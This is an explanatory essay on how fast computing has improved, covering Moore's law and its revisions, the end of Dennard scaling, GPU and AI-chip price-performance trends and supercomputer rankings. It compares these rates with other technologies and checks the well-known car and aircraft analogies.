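Workers still had to attach each transistor by hand. The integrated circuit removed that step by printing many components and their connections onto one piece of silicon. These circuits spread through computers only in the 1960s, so they contributed little to the first twenty years of rapid growth.

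### Moore's law and its revisions

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, wrote about the economics of these circuits in the magazine *Electronics* in 1965. Processing a wafer of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so adding more lowers the cost of each. But a crowded circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had doubled every year and forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

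Moore's forecast turned out well, though he based it on little evidence. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points on Moore's graph, for circuits with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965.

Geometry helps explain how the growth could last. A circuit is flat, so fitting twice as many components into the same area only requires making each one 71 percent as wide. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings, a circuit holds 33.5 million times as many components, but manufacturing only has to be about 5,800 times as precise.

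In 1975 Moore revised the forecast and said doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. Part of the earlier growth had come from cleverer layouts that wasted less of the chip, and Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the room that was left. But those memories failed because natural background radiation corrupted their contents, and growth slowed to about the rate Moore had forecast almost immediately, rather than by the end of the decade.

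People later applied the law to the density of memory chips, the number of transistors in a processor and the speed of a processor, with doubling times ranging from 18 months to more than two years. Memory density, for example, doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Much of the law's reputation for accuracy comes from these changes, because each new version described a trend that was already under way. The law was also partly self-fulfilling. Brooks describes how memory makers knew when customers would expect the next size of chip, and computer designers could plan around parts that didn't exist yet.

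Comparisons with Moore's law depend on which version is used. Nordhaus writes that Moore's revised forecast was a doubling every 18 months, or 46 percent a year in logarithmic terms, and finds that computing power grew 18 percentage points faster than this between 1982 and 2001. Moore actually forecast a doubling every two years, or 35 percent a year, which would widen the gap to about 29 points.

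### Why smaller transistors were faster, until about 2004

More transistors don't automatically make a faster computer. For about thirty years they did, because of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor, and also its voltage, by the same number k:

1. The charge that the transistor needs per volt (its capacitance) falls by a factor of k. Its area is k² times smaller, but the insulating layer is k times thinner, which cancels part of the reduction.
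2. The current through it also falls by a factor of k.
3. The switching delay is capacitance × voltage / current, which changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k. The transistor switches k times as fast.
4. Its power use is voltage × current, which falls by a factor of k².
5. The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so power per unit of area stays the same.

With k = 1.4, a chip has twice as many transistors and each switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip can do about 2.8 times as many operations per second with no increase in power or heat.

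The rule failed because transistors leak current when they are off. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, a ratio that depends on temperature and doesn't improve as transistors shrink. Electrons also began to pass straight through the insulating layer, which was only a few atoms thick by then. On a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage became a large part of the chip's power consumption, and designers stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

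If the voltage stays constant, power per unit of area rises as transistors shrink. The power a transistor uses for switching is capacitance × voltage² × switching rate. Shrinking by a factor of k divides the capacitance by k and multiplies the switching rate by k, so each transistor uses as much power as before. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so power per unit of area doubles when k = 1.4. Even if the switching rate doesn't increase, power per unit of area rises by 40 percent.

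Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, and clock speeds, which set the pace of a processor's steps, stalled soon afterwards. In Nordhaus's data, the median clock speed rose from 8 million ticks per second in the 1980s to 1.8 billion (1.8 GHz) in 2000–2006. Had clock speeds kept growing at the latest rate in those data, processors would now run at around 1,000 GHz. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that became the world's top-ranked in 2026, runs at 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

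### More work per tick

Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, so chip makers could fit more of them on each chip and used them to do more operations at the same time, first by putting several cores on each processor. But if a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must run one after another, 16 cores make it only 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast.

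Graphics processors (GPUs) take this much further. A conventional core devotes much of its area to running one stream of instructions quickly, for instance by guessing which instruction comes next. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers. This suits both colouring millions of pixels and training neural networks, and researchers increasingly used GPUs for training from about 2010.

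Earlier attempts at unconventional computers had mostly failed. Brooks attributes this to Moore's law, since ordinary processors had become faster than an unusual machine by the time it was ready. GPUs survived because video games needed more computing power than ordinary processors could provide. The end of Dennard scaling probably made specialisation more attractive, because conventional processors no longer got much faster every year.

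The next step was circuits for matrix multiplication. Google built its Tensor Processing Units for this purpose, and in 2017 Nvidia added similar circuits to its GPUs. Nvidia's first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one step, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions. A chip uses energy and time to fetch and decode each instruction, so doing 128 operations with one instruction saves a lot of both.

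Chip speed has grown fastest for short number formats. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. For 64-bit numbers, the estimates range from 2.05 to 3.79 years. Over a decade, these rates multiply speed by about 130 for 16-bit numbers, 60 for 32-bit, and 6 to 30 for 64-bit. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. By these trends, the number of 16-bit operations a chip must do on each byte from memory to stay busy has doubled about every two and a half years.

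### The slowdown in conventional processors

Coyle and Hampton extended the cost record to 2022, using prices and test scores for conventional processors (CPUs) and peak 32-bit speeds for GPUs. The rates they print, such as 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 percent a year, are in base-10 logarithms, so they must be multiplied by 2.3 to compare them with Nordhaus's 45 percent, which uses natural logarithms. Read as base-10 logarithms, the printed rates add up to about two orders of magnitude over the whole period, which matches the total fall in CPU costs they report.

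| Annual fall in cost after inflation (natural logarithms) | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation on CPUs, average of four tests | 45% | 21% | 3% |
| Calculation on GPUs, 32-bit | | 33% (from 2006) | 19% |
| US producer price index for semiconductors | 6% | 5% | 3% |

After conversion, the CPU rate for 2000–2005 equals Nordhaus's average since 1945. The cost of CPU calculation fell less than half as fast in the following decade. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says the decline slowed in the mid-2010s but not earlier. That timing fits the speed at which processors handle many tasks at once, but not the cost estimates.

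The 3 percent figure for 2015–2022 probably overstates the slowdown. On the two tests that run many tasks at once, costs fell by 10 and 12 percent a year. One of the single-task tests lowers the average because the cost of its floating-point work rose by 14 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses pushed up the prices of processors that did well on floating-point work, and that the shortages after 2020 raised them further.

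How fast the overall cost of computing has fallen since 2015 depends on how much of the work runs on GPUs, and nobody has good figures for that. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. If GPUs did 5 percent of the work by the end of the period, the cost fell by 4 percent a year. If the GPU share matched that of supercomputers, where it reached 45 percent, the cost fell by 14 percent a year. If the share grew to 50 percent, the cost fell by 19 percent a year.

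Their GPU figures probably also understate the gains for AI, because they use peak 32-bit speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses the same measure, notes that AI training typically runs in faster formats with fewer bits.

### The fastest machines

Supercomputers give a longer record of speed alone. LineShine is first on the list published on 16 November 2026 (TOP500, 2026), with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. ENIAC performed very roughly 500 operations per second. LineShine is thus 4.4 × 10¹⁵ times as fast, which over 80 years is growth by a factor of 1.57 a year, or a logarithmic growth rate of 45 percent a year.

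The match with Nordhaus's 45 percent is a coincidence, because his figure measures computing per dollar and this one measures the speed of the biggest machine built. The ENIAC figure is also rough, because the machine could do about 5,000 additions per second but far fewer multiplications, and it had no floating-point hardware. Starting from 5,000 instead of 500 lowers the annual factor only to 1.52, since a tenfold error is small beside fifteen orders of magnitude of growth.

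Most of the speedup from ENIAC to LineShine came from doing more in each clock tick. ENIAC's clock ticked 100,000 times a second, and LineShine's is about 15,500 times as fast, but the number of operations per tick grew by a factor of about 280 billion. ENIAC averaged 500 operations per second, or about one every 200 ticks. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, and each completes about 100 operations per tick.

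Growth in the leading supercomputer's speed has slowed, though, from 88 percent a year between June 1993 and November 2006 to 57 percent a year over the next twenty years. Nordhaus compares the first rate (which he gives as 87 percent) with the rates for his sample of smaller computers and concludes that supercomputers improved faster. But the 87 percent is an ordinary annual percentage increase, while his other rates are logarithmic. Converted to a logarithmic rate, it is 63 percent, which is still above the growth in the smaller computers' speed but close to the rate at which their cost fell.

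The combined speed of all 500 machines on the list has grown unevenly. TOP500 (2020) described a flattening growth curve in November 2020, when the total had risen only from 2.22 to 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in half a year. By June 2026 it had reached 18.73 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), an average increase of 44 percent a year since November 2020. Five months later, the ten fastest machines were unchanged and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever.

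Large computers are still being built, but some are missing from the rankings because owners choose whether to submit results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and an American supercomputing centre among those that run the test without submitting. The largest AI sites also have far more computing power than supercomputers such as El Capitan. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 90 times El Capitan's result on the test that allows short number formats, although the Colossus figure is a peak and El Capitan's is a measurement.

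### Energy

Calculations per unit of energy have improved almost as fast as calculations per dollar. Under Koomey's law, a rule of thumb named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, they double about every 1.6 years. ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts and did roughly one operation per 300 joules. El Capitan does 60.94 billion operations per joule, according to TOP500's June 2026 list. Efficiency therefore improved about 18 trillion times between the two machines, doubling every 1.8 years on average.

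More recent estimates show energy efficiency growing more slowly. Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years, and gives the H100 a peak of 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA reports that KAIROS in Toulouse, the most efficient supercomputer of June 2026, reached 73.3 billion FLOP/s per watt with 64-bit numbers. The H100 figure is about 19 times as high, but it is the peak for a single chip using shorter numbers.

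KAIROS and the next three machines in the efficiency ranking all use Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, from the same generation as the H100 of 2022. Nvidia was selling newer Blackwell chips by the time of the ranking, but it had designed them mainly to be faster in short number formats, so an older chip could still be more efficient for 64-bit work.

Energy now limits computing more directly than it did in the 1990s. Under Dennard scaling, a chip of a given size used about the same power in each generation. The power use of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has instead doubled about every 15 years. It has grown more slowly than their speed, but operators now run hundreds of thousands of these GPUs.

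### AI chips since 2023

For AI chips, estimates of annual growth in performance per dollar have risen. Rahman (2024) estimated around 30 percent. The Nvidia trends above imply about 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic, since speed doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 49 percent a year since 2023.

These numbers measure different things, so they don't establish that progress has sped up. For the 30 percent estimate, Epoch AI took the release price of a server with eight GPUs, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation. The newer figure is an average over all the money that buyers spent on AI chips in each quarter, so it changes when buyers switch between chips, even if no chip gets better or cheaper.

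Between the first and second quarters of 2023, at the start of the series, performance per dollar rose slightly for both the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's main AI chips at the time. But the average over all spending fell by about 6 percent, as calculated from Epoch AI's table. It fell because buyers shifted towards the H100, which gave less performance per dollar than the group of other chips, and because performance per dollar also fell for that group.

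Performance per dollar stayed nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. Most of the rise thus came from a single generation of chips, and a trend fitted only to data up to mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

### Is Moore's law over?

Brooks declares Moore's law over after fifty years, and by the law he means the shrinking of components on silicon. In his account, the equipment kept getting more accurate, but the components are now too small for designers to keep halving them. His claim is about components per unit of area, which is close to what Moore wrote about in 1965.

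Nvidia's transistor counts are consistent with such a slowdown. Blackwell came two years after the H100, and each of its two pieces of silicon has only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100, well short of Moore's two-year doubling. The total per chip rose faster than Moore's rate, from 80 billion to 208 billion, because Blackwell combines two pieces. This comparison covers only one generation, and the two chips use closely related manufacturing processes, so the figures don't establish the long-run rate.

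People who say that Moore's law continues usually mean that AI chips are still getting faster. Some cite Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which GPU performance doubles about every 1.08 years. The measured doubling time for Nvidia's data-centre chips is longer, at 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers. Comparing chips across different number formats can easily produce the faster rate. From the H100 to Rubin, for example, speed rises 25-fold when the format changes, a doubling every 10 months, but fourfold for 16-bit numbers, a doubling every two years.

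Calculations per dollar is another measure, and its growth depends on the type of program. Programs that must run their steps in sequence on a CPU gained little after the mid-2000s. For matrix multiplication in short number formats, calculations per dollar have grown at a logarithmic rate of 40 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's figures. That is slightly below the average of 45 percent for all computing from 1945 to 2006. Before 2004, most of the improvement came from shrinking transistors and benefited every program. Much of it now comes from chips suited to one kind of arithmetic, which benefit only the programs that can use them.

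## Comparing computing with other technologies

The amount of computing a dollar buys grew at a logarithmic 45 percent a year after 1945. Nordhaus shows how unusual this is by comparing it with electricity. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computer power fell by 47 percent a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Over fifty years, the first rate makes a product 20 times cheaper and the second makes it 16 billion times cheaper.

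This comparison is fair because both figures are prices relative to wages and cover the early decades of a technology. Comparisons that mix different quantities, deflators or periods can be very misleading.

### What a fair comparison needs

The deflator is whatever a price is measured against. Suppose a product's dollar price stays the same for a year while other prices rise 3 percent and wages rise 5 percent. Its price has then fallen by about 3 percent after inflation and about 5 percent relative to wages. The choice of deflator hardly matters for computing, where it only changes the annual rate of improvement from 45 percent to 47, but for a technology that improves by 2 percent a year, it can double the rate or reduce it to zero.

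A fair comparison also has to use the same kind of quantity, because efficiency has an upper limit, while a price can halve any number of times. Steam turbogenerators, which turn heat into electricity in power stations, became about 1.5 percent more efficient each year during the twentieth century, a 4.5-fold improvement overall. By 2000, good ones converted roughly 40 percent of the heat, so another century at that rate would take them to an impossible 180 percent.

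Computing has also improved faster than other technologies in energy efficiency. Calculations per unit of energy have doubled about every 1.6 years, partly because computers started so far from their physical limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. Even if each operation erases several thousand bits, the chip uses tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

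Hardly any technology improves at a steady pace, so the size of almost any lead claimed for computing depends on the decade chosen. For example, the cost of computing fell more than three times as fast in 1985–95 as in the decade before.

### Slow and fast improvers

In *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and materials, argues that microchips have given people unrealistic expectations of progress in other fields. He calculated long-run rates for food, energy, materials and transport. His 5.6 percent rate for travel speed matches his underlying figures only if it is calculated as a logarithmic rate, so his rates are directly comparable with Nordhaus's, which are also logarithmic.

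Smil's selection leaves out several technologies that improved much faster. The table adds hard disks, using the density figures in Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, and three price series. Our World in Data puts solar modules at about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, and reports that the price of lithium-ion cells fell 97 percent between 1991 and 2018. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022. The sequencing costs are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would add two or three percentage points to the annual rate of improvement.

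| What improved | Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Time to double (or halve, for costs) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1958–2015 | almost 0 | | IEEE Spectrum |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | 1.5% | 46 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | 1.7% | 41 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| US maize yield | since 1950 | 2% | 35 years | IEEE Spectrum |
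| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Price of electricity relative to wages | first 50 years | 6% | 12 years | Nordhaus |
| Price of lithium-ion cells | 1991–2018 | 13% | 5.3 years | Our World in Data |
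| Price of solar modules | 1976–2019 | 13% | 5.3 years | Our World in Data |
| Data per square inch of hard disk | 1956–2005 | 36% | 1.9 years | Scientific American |
| Price of computing relative to wages | six decades after the Second World War | 47% | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | 59% | 1.2 years | National Human Genome Research Institute |

Smil concludes that technologies other than microchips improve an order of magnitude more slowly. That is true of the ones he chose, but too strong as a general rule. Solar modules and batteries improved about five times as fast as indoor lamps. Smil counts solar cells among the technologies that benefited from microelectronics, but advances in batteries depended little on it.

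The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen at a faster rate than the cost of computing, though over a much shorter period. More than half of the fall, on a logarithmic scale, came between late 2007 and mid-2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Computing got cheaper by about 67 percent a year in its best two decades, from 1985 to 2005. Coyle and Hampton's estimates for conventional processors average only about 21 percent a year from 2000 to 2022, roughly the same years as the sequencing data. Sequencing therefore improved much faster than processors in this century, but computing kept up a similar pace for three times as long. The total gain is about five orders of magnitude for sequencing and twelve for computing.

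Disk density grew 50-million-fold over 49 years. Computing per dollar, growing at 45 percent a year, rose nearly 4-billion-fold over the same period. Scientific American's claim that not even silicon chips could match the progress in disks may be true of chip density, but it isn't true of the price of computing.

### Studies of many technologies at once

A table like this depends on what its author includes. Several research groups have tried to reduce this dependence by collecting as many technologies as they could or by sorting them systematically.

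*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) groups technologies by what they do, so a data series continues when one device replaces another, as when transistors replaced valves. Koh and Magee had studied the storage, transport and transformation of information in a 2006 paper, and this one studies the same three functions for energy, using more than a century of data for each. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 percent. Neither group showed sudden jumps or clear signs of levelling off.

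The top of the information range is lower than Nordhaus's 45 percent, probably because the series include the slow decades before the 1940s. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed six of the information series and found that growth had sped up in all of them. An average over a century therefore understates the recent rate and overstates the early one.

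Two years later, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, looked at the inflation-adjusted cost of 62 products, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. They needed at least ten consecutive years of data on cost and production for each, and tested which of several formulas best predicted later costs from earlier ones. Two of the best were:

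- Moore's law in a general form, where cost falls by a constant percentage each year: cost = B × e^(−mt);
- Wright's law, where cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w).

Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were close because production also tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, the two formulas give the same curve, with w = m/g. For example, if cost falls by 10 percent a year and cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, w is one third, and each doubling of production lowers cost by 21 percent. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether chips got cheaper because time passed or because factories made more of them.

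In this sample, information technologies followed the same kind of curve as the other technologies, only with a steeper slope. The sample isn't random, since it consists of products with good records, but it does include many mundane ones.

### Predicting rates from patents

Most technologies have no long record of performance. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated their rates from patents instead:

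1. They sorted about 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 groups, or domains. The patents in a domain share a category in both the US and the international classification, and each domain has at least 100 of them.
2. They measured how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. To correct for differences in citation habits, they compared the result with 1,000 randomly rewired networks and ranked it from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year.
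3. They fitted a formula to 30 technologies with known improvement rates and applied it to every domain.

Apart from a correction factor, the formula is:

annual rate = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974)

An average patent centrality of 0.5 corresponds to an improvement rate of about 15 percent a year, and 0.7 to about 54 percent. The reasoning is that a technology with central patents can draw on advances in many other fields. In earlier work on the 30 technologies, a similar measure had a strong correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

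The average technology domain improves by 19 percent a year, and 83 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. Mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles improve most slowly, at 1.9 percent. The rate is 2.8 percent for candles, 14 percent for combustion engines, 42.6 percent for semiconductor devices and 44.9 percent for fibre-optic transmission. Only 201 domains, or 11 percent, improve faster than the 36.5 percent a year that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits.

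Individual estimates can be far off, though the one for batteries and fuel cells, 13.3 percent, agrees well with the fall in battery prices. The estimate for magnetic storage, 19.5 percent, is about half the measured growth in disk density. The estimate for making, detecting and copying biological molecules, a domain that overlaps with the chemistry of DNA sequencing, is only 5.6 percent. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of attribute, because the formula gives a rate but does not specify what is improving.

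The highest estimates are especially doubtful. The estimate for network management software is 228.8 percent a year. Because the paper defines its rates as exponents, this means nearly tenfold growth each year and about 9-billion-fold growth in a decade. Nobody has measured anything like it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports that measured rates in this line of research ran from 3 to 65 percent, so the formula is extrapolating well beyond its data.

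The overall pattern of estimated improvement rates is more believable than the extreme estimates. The rates form a continuous, lopsided distribution, with many slow technologies and a long tail of fast ones. Chips are in the upper part, with no gap between them and slower technologies. Most of the domains in the tail involve software or telecommunications, so better chips probably account for much of their rapid improvement. Computing seems to be at the top of this range, but it stayed there for an exceptionally long time.

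### Why computing improved faster

For about thirty years, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cheaper and reduced its power use. Engineers in most other fields have to trade such goals against each other. Transistors can shrink because a calculation needs no particular physical size. A chip can represent the same 1 with a hundred thousand electrons or with a thousand. Cars and aircraft can't shrink in the same way because they have to carry people.

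Moving a vehicle faster also takes more energy. The power needed to overcome air resistance is:

power = ½ × air density × drag coefficient × frontal area × speed³

A vehicle needs eight times the power to overcome air resistance at twice the speed. A trip of the same distance takes half as long, so it uses four times the energy. Designers can reduce drag by streamlining the vehicle, and aircraft can fly high where the air is thin, but doubling the speed still takes eight times the power. Under Dennard's rule, by contrast, a transistor half as wide switched faster and used an eighth of the energy per switch.

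Solar cells are a useful test because most are made of silicon, like chips. Sunlight delivers at most about 1,000 watts per square metre, so a cell with half the area produces half the power. Manufacturers made solar modules cheaper with better factories, thinner silicon and higher efficiency, but they couldn't get the same power from ever smaller cells. The price of modules fell quickly, by 13 percent a year, but the price of computing fell much faster.

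The history of calculating machines supports the same conclusion. Mechanical calculators also processed information, but they used wheels and levers, and they improved slowly until electronic components replaced most of the moving parts.

Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, adds that technologies that improve by getting smaller have more room to improve than those that improve by getting bigger. Blast furnaces, for example, improve by getting bigger. In a study that Basnet and Magee cite, doubling the size of a furnace lowered its costs by about 40 percent. At that rate, cutting costs by a factor of a trillion would take 54 doublings, and a furnace that started at 1,000 cubic metres would end up nearly as large as the Moon by volume.

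Another explanation is that chips are easier to divide into parts that engineers can improve separately, because a digital circuit only has to pass on a recognisable 0 or 1. In power systems, the parts depend on each other more. For instance, a transmitter and a receiver have to match electrically to transfer as much power as possible, so changing one means changing the other. Designers also give many parts several jobs to save weight and space, and have to deal with side effects such as corrosion in batteries.

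Suppose a redesign has an even chance of improving each part it affects, and engineers keep it only if all those parts improve. A change that affects one part succeeds half the time, while a change that affects five succeeds once in 32. Basnet and Magee built a model in which interactions between parts, together with the effects of size, explain why technologies improve at different rates. The model fits several known facts, but they call for further research to test its predictions independently.

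Money seems to explain less. Magee compares three industries between 1965 and 2004:

| Industry | R&D spending, 1965 | R&D spending, 2004 | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | under 1% |

Singh and colleagues also find that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. Neither result is conclusive, because patent counts are a crude measure of effort, the performance of drugs is hard to put into one number, and chips might well have improved more slowly with a smaller budget. But spending alone doesn't produce a growth rate like that of computing.

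Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, but Magee doubts that this was the main cause of the fast progress, because more than 40 other long-run series also show exponential improvement, at about 1 to 45 percent a year, without a famous prediction behind them. This comparison doesn't rule out that Moore's forecast made chips improve somewhat faster.

### How much depends on the attribute and the dates

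Air travel shows how easily a growth rate can change. Ocean liners crossed the sea at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958, a rise of 5.6 percent a year. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. The growth rate is therefore about 2.8 percent a year from 1900 to 2015, but almost zero from 1958 to 2015. Had the earlier rate continued after 1958, airliners would have flown at about 21,500 km/h by 2015.

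Even "speed of travel" can be measured in different ways. The speed of the fastest airliner in service kept growing at 5.4 percent a year until 1976, when Concorde began carrying passengers at about 2,150 km/h, and fell by more than half when Concorde retired in 2003. Airliners mostly stay below the speed of sound because drag rises sharply near it, and Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than its slower rivals. Ordinary airliners have gained almost no speed since 1958, but manufacturers kept making them safer and more fuel-efficient for decades.

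Computing has the same weakness. A critic who picks clock speed, which stalled soon after 2004, can make computing look like aviation after 1958.

The objection is a good reason to distrust exact rankings, such as whether DNA sequencing has improved faster than computing, but it matters less for the comparison with transport. Even in its best 58 years, the speed of travel grew by only 5.6 percent a year, and no choice of start date brings its growth near the long-run rate for computing.

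### Faster computing and human welfare

Computing power has grown far more than living standards. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States was about equal to one person calculating by hand in the middle of the twentieth century, and about a trillion times that by 2005. Output per person roughly tripled over the same period.

One reason is that people do their most valuable calculations first. As computing gets cheaper, they also use it for things that matter less, stopping roughly when another calculation would be worth no more than it costs. So when the price of a calculation falls by a factor of a trillion, the value of the last calculation falls by about as much.

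If someone spends $100 a year on computing regardless of the price, each halving of the price is worth $100 × ln 2, or about $69 a year, under the standard economic measure of what buyers gain from a lower price. A trillionfold fall in price is about 40 halvings, worth around $2,800 a year. That gain is large relative to $100 of spending, but it grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Real spending on computers rose a great deal, which makes the gain larger than in this example.

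A technology's effect on the whole economy also depends on its share of the economy. Nordhaus treats the contribution of a type of equipment as roughly proportional to its share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of improvement contributed about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. By the same rule, equipment that makes up 20 percent of the capital stock and improves by 2.5 percent a year contributes as much as equipment that makes up 1 percent and improves by 50 percent a year.

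## Checking the comparisons with cars and aircraft

Most people meet the growth of computing through an analogy: if cars had improved as fast as computers, a Rolls-Royce would cost a few dollars. Such a claim contains a growth rate, and a reader can recover it in two steps:

factor = imagined speed / real speed, or real price / imagined price

annual logarithmic rate = ln(factor) / years

### The Rolls-Royce

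The earliest version of the car comparison that Cortada, an IBM researcher, had found appeared in Fortune on 5 June 1978. There, an IT executive said that if the car industry had matched the computer industry's progress over the previous 30 years, it could offer a Rolls-Royce for $2.50 that ran 2 million miles on a gallon.

The quotation gives no starting price or mileage, so the factors of improvement depend on what we assume. If a Rolls-Royce cost $50,000 and ran 10 miles on a gallon, the factors are 20,000 for price and 200,000 for fuel economy, or 33 and 41 percent a year. Doubling the assumed price would raise the first rate by only 2.3 percentage points, and doubling the assumed mileage would lower the second by the same amount. By Nordhaus's rates for each decade, computing became about 120,000 times cheaper between 1948 and 1978, or 39 percent a year. By Koomey's law, it became about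 440,000 times more energy-efficient, or 43 percent a year. The executive's comparison was therefore in the right range and, if anything, understated the improvement in computing.

The figures changed in later versions of the comparison. Time magazine's article on the computer as Machine of the Year for 1982 described a Rolls-Royce that cost $2.75 and got 3 million miles per gallon, and credited "one computer expert". By 1989 the numbers were part of a joke and no longer an estimate. The InfoWorld columnist Robert X. Cringely wrote that year that the car would cost $100, get a million miles per gallon, and explode once a year, killing everyone inside, as quoted in *If the automobile had followed the same development as the computer…* (2004). By Nordhaus's rates, computing became about 90 times cheaper between 1978 and 1989, so an updated Rolls-Royce should have cost about three cents.

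In another version, Bill Gates boasts of $25 cars that run 1,000 miles on a gallon, and General Motors replies that cars built like Microsoft's software would crash twice a day. The web page *If cars were like computers* reprints the exchange, but its owner found it online "without an attribution" and asked readers where it came from, so neither statement is safe to cite as real.

### The Boeing 767

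Writers usually credit the aircraft comparison to Toong and Gupta's 1982 Scientific American article, *Personal computers*. In the commonly quoted version, if aircraft had improved at the computer industry's pace for 25 years, a Boeing 767 would cost $500 and circle the globe in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel. These figures come from later quotations, so anyone reusing them should check the printed article first.

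Circling the globe in 20 minutes requires a speed of about 120,000 km/h, roughly 136 times that of an ordinary jet airliner, which is growth of 20 percent a year. If a real 767 cost $40 million, a price of $500 is an improvement by a factor of 80,000, or 45 percent a year.

Nordhaus's rates imply that computing became only about 5,300 times cheaper between 1957 and 1982, so the $500 aircraft overstates the fall in price by a factor of about 15. The comparison understates the gain in speed, because Nordhaus's median computer was already about 630 times as fast in the 1970s as in the 1950s.

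### Intel's Beetle

The best-documented version of the car comparison comes from Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, who told it at a party for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law on 11 May 2015. *Intel celebrates Moore's Law… with Gordon Moore* (Lashinsky, 2015) reports his claim that a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle that had improved like Intel's chips would travel at 300,000 miles per hour, run 2 million miles on a gallon and cost four cents. According to The Irish Times' *Moore's Law, still proving itself true after 50 years*, Krzanich was comparing the 4004, Intel's first microprocessor, with a fifth-generation Core i5, and called the car figures a rough calculation by Intel engineers.

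The factors were 3,500 for performance, 90,000 for energy efficiency and 60,000 for cost. Over 44 years, these equal compound improvements of 20, 30 and 28 percent a year. Undoing these improvements in the car figures gives a 1971 Beetle with a top speed of 86 miles per hour, fuel economy of 22 miles per gallon and a price of $2,400, which is about right.

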